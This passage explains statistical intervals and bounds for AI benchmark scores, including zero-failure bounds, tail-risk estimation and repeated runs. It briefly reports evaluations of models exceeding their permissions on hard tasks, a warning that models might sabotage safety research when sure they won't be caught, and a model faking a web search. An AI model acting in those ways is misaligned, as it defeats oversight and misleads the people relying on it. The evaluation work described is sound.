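In general, software computes the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval from the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

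If the outcomes are binomial, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations, whatever the true rate is. Statisticians call it exact for that reason, though its actual coverage is usually above 95%. Suppose the true rate is 98% and there are 50 cases. Even a perfect score gives an interval that includes 98%, so the Clopper–Pearson interval misses the true rate only when the system fails four or more cases. That happens 1.8% of the time, which makes the coverage 98.2%. Wilson's interval also misses when there are exactly three failures, and its coverage is 92.2%. Exactly three failures occur in 6% of evaluations, and a method's interval contains the true rate in either all of those evaluations or none of them, so neither method can have exactly 95% coverage. Clopper–Pearson always keeps coverage at 95% or above, which makes its interval wider.

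For a mid-range score, the guaranteed interval extends only roughly half a case beyond Wilson's at each end, which is one percentage point with 50 cases and a tenth of a point with 500. The guarantee is worth the extra width when a single interval will settle a high-stakes decision, such as whether a filter for dangerous requests is reliable enough to release the model behind it. The developer can't know whether the filter's true rate falls where Wilson's coverage dips, and if it does, good average coverage over other true rates helps little. In a table of two hundred benchmark scores, average coverage matters more, and the extra width mostly makes the table less informative.

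### Intervals from a Beta posterior

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the true rate and updates it with the score. The probability of k passes in n cases is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the prior is Beta(a, b), multiplying the two simply adds the exponents, and the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the posterior distribution. The parameters a and b of the beta prior act like passes and failures that the evaluator counted before the test began.

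Two priors are common when the evaluator doesn't want to favour any particular rate. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It gives Astra a posterior of Beta(50, 2) and an interval of 89.6% to 99.5%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives an interval of 91.0% to 99.8%. The Jeffreys posterior lies halfway between the two Beta distributions that supply the Clopper–Pearson ends, so its interval is similar to Clopper–Pearson's but narrower, because it omits the half case that Clopper–Pearson adds on each side.

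Only this method gives the probability that the true rate exceeds some value, which is what most readers want to know. For Astra, the probability that the true rate is above 95% is 73% under the uniform prior and 84% under the Jeffreys prior. The gap is large because the data contain only one failure, and the uniform prior adds one imaginary failure while the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. With 20 observed failures, the choice between these priors would hardly matter.

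An evaluator could instead shorten the interval by using a narrower prior based on how earlier models scored. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise caution with such priors. The benefit depends on the prior being right, which evaluators seldom know, and readers may suspect that the evaluator chose it to make the model look good.

### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* replaces formulas with simulation. To apply it to a benchmark of n cases, one

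1. draws n results at random from the n observed results, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all;
2. computes the pass rate of this resample;
3. repeats the first two steps thousands of times; and
4. takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the resampled pass rates.

For Astra this gives 94% to 100%. The lower end is nearly the same as Wald's because the simulation and the Wald standard error both treat the observed score as the true rate. When each result is a pass or a failure, the number of passes in a resample follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the observed score. More resamples don't help, since they only reproduce that distribution more precisely.

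The bootstrap is still useful for scores that have no simple formula, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real instances it finds. For small samples, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before resampling. This moves the lower end of Astra's bootstrap interval from 94% to about 90%. In Anglin's simulations, the adjusted bootstrap consistently reached 95% coverage, while the ordinary bootstrap rarely did at a true rate of 95%.

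### Two scores compared

The table adds the 27 out of 50 that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored on the same physics problems.

| Method | 49 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 94.1% to 101.9% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Bootstrap | 94.0% to 100% | 40.0% to 68.0% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 40.4% to 67.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 89.4% to 99.9% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 89.6% to 99.5% | 40.3% to 67.1% |
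| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 91.0% to 99.8% | 40.3% to 67.3% |

For the mid-range score, all six lower ends are within about a point of each other, and so are the upper ends, so the choice of method wouldn't change anyone's conclusion about DeepSeek's model. Wilson's interval is a point shorter than Wald's here, so better coverage doesn't always require a wider interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that several of the better methods give shorter intervals than Wald's on average, except when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

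### What simulations show

Researchers have also measured coverage by simulating many evaluations with known true rates.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), or 80,000 evaluations in all. They computed each type of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than intended, especially in the small evaluations. Even at 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate in only 92.5% of evaluations. Coverage for Wilson's interval and the Beta posterior stayed close to the intended level at every size.

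Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall a "fairly catastrophic failure". That seems strong for an average of 2.5 points at 100 questions, though some cases are worse. If a system's true rate is 98%, the Wald interval has 87% coverage at 100 questions, compared with 95% for Wilson's.

The design also favours the Bayesian interval, because when the true rates come from a uniform distribution and the interval uses a uniform prior, its average coverage is 95% by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which the rates came from other distributions or stayed fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. When the rates clustered in a narrow range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. In general, the Bayesian intervals still did at least as well as the Wald intervals.

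*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a larger comparison from September 2026, which Arawjo ran to choose the default methods for the statistics package evalstats. For the synthetic pass/fail data, Arawjo fixed 12 true rates between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 evaluations for each combination of true rate and evaluation size. For the real data, Arawjo drew small random samples from language models' results on larger benchmarks and treated each model's score on the full benchmark as its true rate. The model results came from a public collection and from six models that Arawjo ran on nine benchmarks. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

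| Method | Synthetic, 15 cases | Synthetic, 100 cases | Real, 15 cases | Real, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 96.3% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals had 98.6% coverage at 15 synthetic cases. Their average coverage over all sample sizes was about 97.5% on both synthetic and real data. They were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals.

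Arawjo also found that, at each method's worst combination of true rate and test size, coverage was 95% for Clopper–Pearson, 91% for Wilson, 89% for Jeffreys and 17% for both Wald and the bootstrap. The 17% comes from small tests that usually end in a score of exactly 100% or 0%, where both intervals have zero width. Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass/fail scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases. The Jeffreys interval did about as well as Wilson, but Arawjo passed it over mainly to keep the package's methods non-Bayesian.

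At 100 cases, the Wald interval looks fine on real data, which seems to contradict the synthetic result. The results probably differ because the true rates do. Seven of Arawjo's 12 synthetic rates are within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval performs worst. Wald intervals are widest for mid-range scores, and they were about a third wider on average on the real data, so the real scores were probably closer to the middle. Many of the models were also small. The good result at 100 cases is therefore little reassurance for a frontier model that passes nearly everything.

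Anglin tested sample sizes from 10 to 250 at true rates from 50% to 95%, with text classifiers in mind, and got similar results. With fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% at the higher true rates and sometimes 60% or less. Anglin considers the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all reasonable and prefers Agresti–Coull because it is simple.

### The dispute over the normal approximation

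Miller recommends the normal approximation for language model evaluations. The central limit theorem applies to any score with a finite variance as long as there are many questions, so the same formula works for pass/fail scores and for partial credit, which the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas don't cover. It also extends easily to groups of related questions and to differences between models. Miller considers the bootstrap, which is common in evaluation software, unnecessary for simple averages, and critics of the normal approximation agree for different reasons.

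Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they object that evaluators can't easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods are as easy to use and work just as well when n is large. They also argue that small benchmarks are becoming more common, because difficult and realistic tasks are expensive to write. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions, and one round of the AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems. Even a large benchmark becomes a set of small ones if the developer reports a score for each category.

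For pass/fail scores the objection wins, in my view of the numbers above, because Wilson's interval costs nothing extra.

How much the choice between Wald and Wilson matters depends on the score as well as on n. HumanEval, the smallest benchmark among Miller's examples, has 164 problems. If a model solves 137 of them, Wald gives 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson gives 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference few people would notice. If a later model solves 160, Wald gives 95.2% to 99.9% and Wilson gives 93.9% to 99.0%, so the highest plausible failure rate is 4.8% by Wald and 6.1% by Wilson. The Wald interval therefore becomes unreliable on the same benchmark as models' scores approach 100%.

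The derivation of Wilson's interval shows where the choice stops mattering. The middle of Wilson's interval is closer to 50% than the observed score is, and as a share of the Wald interval's half-width the shift is roughly

1.96 × |p̂ − ½| / √(np̂(1 − p̂)).

The table gives the number of cases at which this share falls to a tenth. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, but at that point the two intervals are the same for most purposes.

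| Pass rate | Cases needed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 220 | 43 |
| 90% | about 680 | 68 |
| 95% | about 1,600 | 82 |
| 98% | about 4,500 | 90 |
| 99% | about 9,300 | 93 |

Near 50% the shift disappears, and 100 cases are plenty. At a true rate of 50%, the Wald and Wilson intervals from 100 cases contain the true rate for the same scores, 41 to 59. For high scores, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of cases, and about 90 failures are enough. The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper gives the limit as "a few hundred datapoints", which is too few for a model that passes 98% of them. With 5,000 cases and a score of 98%, both methods give 97.6% to 98.4%.

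### Which interval to use

The following rule applies when the cases are independent, each case is run once, and the score is not 0% or 100%. Repeated runs or related cases require adjusting n first.

1. Use Wilson's interval by default, whatever the number of cases. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(49, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes it.
2. Use Clopper–Pearson (`method="exact"`) if a costly decision rests on this one interval and the confidence level has to hold at every possible true rate.
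3. Use a Beta posterior to give the probability that the true rate exceeds some value, and state the prior. If there are only a few failures, give the result under both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior.
4. Accept a published Wald interval if the benchmark has at least as many cases as the table above requires for that score. Otherwise recompute the interval from k and n.
5. Keep the bootstrap for scores without a suitable formula, and with fewer than about 100 cases use a version that simulations have shown to work at that size, such as Anglin's.

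## Reading a score of 0% or 100%

OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. The normal approximation is useless for a score of 0% because it gives a standard error of zero. How much the score rules out depends on the number of cases. After 50 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%.

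A published 0% may also be rounded, since two failures in 500 cases give a failure rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%. The calculations below assume a count of exactly zero.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the true rate of the outcome that did not occur. After a perfect score p is the failure rate, and after a score of zero it is the pass rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that the outcome never occurs in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

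(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system has no failures in 300 cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 0.99%, so it could still fail about once in a hundred cases. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of such evaluations would have no failures, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects any higher rate.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Statisticians call the 3/n bound the *rule of three*, and doctors know it from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?".

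The rule's bound is slightly too high when n is small. For 20 cases it is 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. In a published reply to a later article, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound when n is at least 3.

The same bound works for scores of 100% and 0%. If Astra had solved all 50 physics problems, the lower bound on its true pass rate would have been 94.2%, compared with 90.9% for its actual 49. A model that fails all 50 tasks in a test of some dangerous skill could still succeed on 5.8% of such tasks, or one in 17. All of these bounds are for the population rate.

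### Two-sided intervals and the first failure

The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. After zero failures in n cases, its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, since ln 0.025 = −3.69. For 300 cases that is 1.2%. The lower end is 0%, which can't be above the true failure rate, so the 2.5% allowed on that side goes unused. The rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper end.

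Evaluators should choose between a two-sided interval and the 3/n bound before they see the result. If they normally report two-sided intervals but switch to 3/n whenever the count is zero, coverage drops to about 94% for true rates just above 3/n.

After one failure, the upper bound is the rate at which a score this good or better has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For large n, one failure in n cases gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n on the true failure rate, more than 50% higher than the bound with no failures. With 300 cases, the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.6%.

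| Failures in n cases | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 8.8/n |

A failure also shows that the system *can* fail, which no number of passed cases can rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about harmful outputs that evaluators reproduce.

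A single failure can still be evidence that the true rate is low. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, seeing no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a system with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and one failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. So 520 prompts give useful evidence about harm rates near 1% but almost none about rates near 0.1%.

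### How many clean cases a claim needs

Solving the equation for n gives the number of failure-free cases that puts the upper bound below a chosen limit:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

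A system's true failure rate has to be far below the limit for the system to have a good chance of passing such a test. If the rate is half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of finishing without a failure. If it is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

The evaluator can allow one failure by running more cases. For a limit of 1%, this takes 473 cases instead of 299, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% then passes 32% of the time. The evaluator has to choose this rule before testing, because planning 299 cases and extending the test to 473 after seeing one failure gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

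### From tests to a million uses

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.299%. If the system then handles a million similar requests, nearly 3,000 of them could fail and still be consistent with that bound. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of requests a day. At that volume, even a million tests without a failure would not rule out thousands of failures a day.

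A score of 0% may not hold in situations unlike those tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no sabotage of safety research by any of four models, but warned that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would put the upper bound at 4.3 per million conversations. Their own bound is 28.6 per million, nearly seven times higher.

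Their automated audit could overlook a behaviour that appears only a few times, so they assumed it would catch only types that appear at least ten times. The bound is then the rate at which a behaviour would have a 5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which is about 15.7/n. They also allowed for up to ten new types and split the 5% equally among them, so each gets 0.5% and the bound rises to 20/n. With n = 700,000, that is 28.6 per million, so a behaviour just below the bound could still occur in nearly 29,000 of every billion conversations. The assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten appearances has had little testing, since the researchers had only one known new behaviour to try it on.

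Scores of 0% are also a poor way to compare models. In OpenAI's tests with challenging prompts, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both produced extremist content 0.0% of the time. In production, Williams and colleagues measured 0.8 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. An evaluation would need about 65,000 responses to ordinary traffic, all free of extremist content, to rule out the higher rate.

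### What prior knowledge can add

Many people find the rule of three too pessimistic because it doesn't use anything they knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of its first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions, although the old agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues start from a Beta prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper bound is 0.11%.

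With a Beta(1, b) prior for the failure rate, the posterior after n cases with no failures is Beta(1, b + n), and its 95% upper bound is about 3/(n + b). The table shows how 300 such cases change different priors.

| Prior for the failure rate | 95% upper bound before the test | After 0 failures in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99.4% | 0.64% |
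| Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Beta(1, 999), mean 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| Beta(1, 9,999), mean 0.01% | 0.030% | 0.029% |

In the last row, the test has almost no effect on the answer. The first two priors are supposed to be neutral, but their bounds differ by a third. Winkler and colleagues add that neither prior is believable for a rare event, because both give a 50% chance that the failure rate is above 50%.

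They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the mean of a posterior based on expert advice. The cautious bound therefore made the disorder look less likely. The posterior mean or the whole posterior is a better input for this kind of calculation.

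For an AI system, the obvious source of a prior is the previous model. In a study by Williams and colleagues, assuming that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's rates for 20 types of misbehaviour predicted its production rates about as well as their simulation did. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate for extremism rose almost sixfold. Earlier models also can't provide a prior for a new behaviour, such as when GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

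A prior based on the previous model therefore seems reasonable for a failure the developer already tracks, if it is wide enough to allow for a failure rate several times higher or lower. Such a prior is hard to justify for new kinds of failure. In a safety claim, I would put the 3/n bound next to the Bayesian one so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the test rather than the prior.

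### Estimating rates too low to observe

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each case passed or failed. An evaluator who can also measure how close each case came to failing can estimate much lower failure rates.

Jones and colleagues do this with what they call the *elicitation probability* of a request, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a thousand requests for dangerous instructions and still have a small chance of answering each one, and some of those chances are far larger than others. The method predicts the largest chance among many more requests than the evaluator tested:

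1. Measure the elicitation probability π of each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log π).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

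The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. The method assumes that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the theory to apply. It also assumes that the requests users send after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, which may not be true when attackers adapt to the model.

To measure accuracy, Jones and colleagues generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the combinations of sizes and models they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. The forecasts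 also come without intervals. A developer can use them as a warning of a coming problem, but not to certify that a model is safe, because the true risk could be ten times the forecast.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sentence with any answer that a judge model rates as harmful. It uses *importance sampling*, drawing answers from a version of the model whose internal activations have been altered to make harmful answers common. It then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 10,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The average weight over all sampled answers, with harmless ones counted as 0, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

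With 500 samples, this method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. If 500 samples from the original model contained no harmful answers, the upper bound would be 0.6%, sixty times that rate. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it on five fairly small open models. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model paraphrased the request.

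Other methods search for the inputs on which a system tends to fail, then correct for having oversampled them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between roughly 0.1% and 0.01%. Plain random sampling would need about 100 million cases to estimate a rate of 0.01% that precisely. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It divides a behaviour, such as excessively long output, into increasingly severe levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough. The prompts are strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure generates at random, and the estimated probabilities vary a lot with the procedure's settings. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates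 to compare models under identical conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

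## Handling repeated runs and related cases

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra steered a simulated humanoid robot through 100 test episodes and succeeded in 61. The test comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) and has ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or loading a dishwasher. Each task has ten episodes, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout. If the episodes are treated as independent, Wilson's interval runs from 51% to 70%.

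The episodes were not independent, though. Astra succeeded in all ten episodes on four of the tasks and in none of the ten laundry episodes. Someone who had watched the first one or two laundry episodes could have guessed the rest, so the later ones added little information about robot tasks in general. If a second task as hard as the laundry had replaced the toy piano, Astra would have scored 51.

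The choice of tasks can decide a ranking. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 robot tasks, the earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. It did very well on tasks that need general knowledge and struggled with those that need precise movements. With a couple more precise-movement tasks, another model might have ranked first.

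A hundred outcomes can provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones when an evaluator runs one case many times, asks several questions about one passage, or takes many coding tasks from one project.

### Splitting the variance

If a system runs R times on each of N cases, there are n = N × R outcomes. The variance of the pass rate again has one part from the choice of cases and one from luck on each run. Let pᵢ be the probability of a pass on case i. Then σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ over the population (b for "between"), and μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the cases (w for "within").

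Averaging R runs of a case divides the run-to-run part by R and leaves the part from the choice of case alone. Averaging over N independent cases then divides both parts by N, so

variance of the pass rate = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N.

With one run per case, σ_b² and μ_w add up to p(1 − p), which gives the ordinary binomial formula. For the fixed-benchmark rate, the cases stay the same, so only the μ_w/(NR) term remains.

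An evaluator who runs each case at least twice can estimate both parts. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of runs that pass on case i, and s² the sample variance of these shares across the cases. Then

- μ_w is roughly the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × R/(R − 1),
- σ_b² is roughly s² − μ_w/R.

The factor R/(R − 1) corrects for p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) being too small on average when R is small. The second line subtracts the random variation between runs that remains in the shares. Substituting the two estimates into the variance formula gives s²/N, so the standard error for the population rate is s/√N. This is the same as averaging the runs of each case and treating the N averages as the data, which Miller recommends.

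Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts, and the site's own judge graded the programs. With the more detailed prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 runs, with σ_b² = 0.188 and μ_w = 0.055. These values give three quite different standard errors.

| Calculation for GPT-4.1 | Standard error | 95% interval |
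|---|---|---|
| All 495 runs counted as independent | 2.2 points | 55% to 64% |
| Population rate (new problems) | 4.5 points | 51% to 68% |
| Fixed-benchmark rate (these 99 problems) | 1.0 points | 58% to 62% |

The first row, which pools all the runs, is wrong for both true rates.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between cases:

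ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w).

ρ is also the correlation between two outcomes from the same case. At ρ = 0, every case is equally hard, and a repeated run is as informative as a new case. At ρ = 1, every case either always passes or always fails, so repeating it adds no information. The same definition applies to any group, such as the scenes of one robot task or the questions on one passage.

For n outcomes in equal groups of m, substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

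variance of the pass rate = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of outcomes, which is the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative. The table shows the effective number for 100 outcomes.

| Size of each group | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 83 | 67 | 56 |
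| 5 | 83 | 56 | 33 | 24 |
| 10 | 69 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| 20 | 51 | 21 | 10 | 6 |

Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. With groups of 20, ρ = 0.05 cuts the effective sample size roughly in half, though a correlation that small would be hard to notice in the data.

For the robot test, m is 10. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 episodes give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The standard error rises from 4.9 to 11.4 percentage points, and Wilson's interval for 18 effective episodes is about 39% to 80%.

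The published results also limit what ρ can be. Four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes and the laundry task for none, so the other five tasks share 21. ρ ranges from 0.46, if those 21 are spread as evenly as possible, to 0.96, if they are as concentrated as possible. The 100 episodes therefore carry as much information as 10 to 19 independent ones, and ρ = 0.5 gives a number near the top of that range.

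Running more episodes on the same tasks would hardly help. As the groups grow, the effective number approaches the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 20 for ten tasks and ρ = 0.5. Running a thousand episodes per task would therefore raise the effective number only from 18 to 20, whereas adding ten more tasks with ten episodes each would double it to about 36.

The analysis so far concerns robot tasks in general. If the claim is only about these ten tasks in new scenes, variation between tasks no longer adds to the standard error, which is then at most 3.7 points, less than the 4.9 from the binomial formula. But the 3.7 doesn't include variation from practice. Before the evaluation, Astra practised each task in five episodes and wrote notes and code, and all ten evaluation episodes for the task started from a copy of those files. One bad set of notes could therefore spoil all ten episodes.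 Measuring how much the score depends on the practice would require repeating the practice as well as the evaluation.

### What repeated runs can buy

Across the 14 models that Zhou and colleagues tested with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. For five runs, the median implies a design effect of about 4 and a standard error twice the pooled one, so the study's pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. In their simulations, a nominal 95% interval from pooled runs contained the population rate only 60% to 72% of the time. With intervals that allowed for the grouping, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

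Unlimited repetition would reduce the variance from (σ_b² + μ_w)/N to σ_b²/N, so repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + μ_w/σ_b². For the median model this factor was 1.34, which would narrow the interval by 14%. The interval would narrow by 23% for the model that gained most and by 2% for the one that gained least.

Those gains are small because most problems were either easy or hopeless for a given model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, found a similar pattern on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, where four models mostly got the same result on every attempt at a task. Repeated runs help much more in Miller's example, where chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. There μ_w is twice σ_b², so two runs per case cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited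 runs cut it by two thirds, which narrows the interval by 42%. Evaluators need measurements to know which of these situations they are in.

The best number of runs also depends on what new cases cost. Suppose it costs c_p to obtain a case and c_g to run it once. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c_p + R × c_g) cases, and the variance is proportional to

(σ_b² + μ_w/R) × (c_p + R × c_g).

Multiplying this out leaves one term that grows with R, σ_b² × c_g × R, and one that shrinks, μ_w × c_p/R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives Zhou and colleagues' rule:

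R* = √(μ_w × c_p/(σ_b² × c_g)).

With their pooled ratio of 0.28 for μ_w/σ_b², this is 0.53 × √(c_p/c_g). If a new problem costs $20 to write and check and a run costs 20 cents, the best choice is about five runs per problem. If new problems are free, the best choice is one run each, because a new problem always adds at least as much information as a repeat run. Missing the optimum widens the interval only a little. With five runs, the interval would be 1.3% wider than necessary if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

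The rule assumes that the evaluator can get more cases. Often there are no more, as with a published benchmark, and repeating runs is then the only way left to reduce the variance, even if the reduction is small. Repeated runs are also needed to estimate μ_w, σ_b² or ρ, which Zhou and colleagues consider a more important reason to repeat than precision on their benchmark. Two or three runs per case are enough for a rough estimate. In their data, a pilot of that size on half the problems estimated ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

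A perfect score provides no information about ρ, the correlation between runs of the same case. Suppose a system runs ten times on each of 100 cases and never fails. For those 100 cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. For new cases it is 3/100, or 3%, because the system may behave the same way on every run of a case, and then the nine extra runs add nothing about new cases. Both bounds hold whatever the mix of easy and hard cases.

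### How temperature changes the split

The sampling temperature directly affects μ_w. At temperatures near zero, a system does almost the same thing on every run, so μ_w approaches 0 and ρ approaches 1.

In Miller's true-or-false example, lowering the temperature to zero doesn't change the standard error for the population rate when each case is run once. With ten runs per case, the variance is 0.10/N at the normal temperature but still 0.25/N at zero, so the standard error is 58% larger at zero. This is because lowering the temperature turns variance within cases, which repeated runs would reduce, into variance between cases. In Miller's other example, where the chances of passing range from 1/3 to 1, it raises σ_b², the variance between cases, from 1/27 to 3/16, a fivefold increase.

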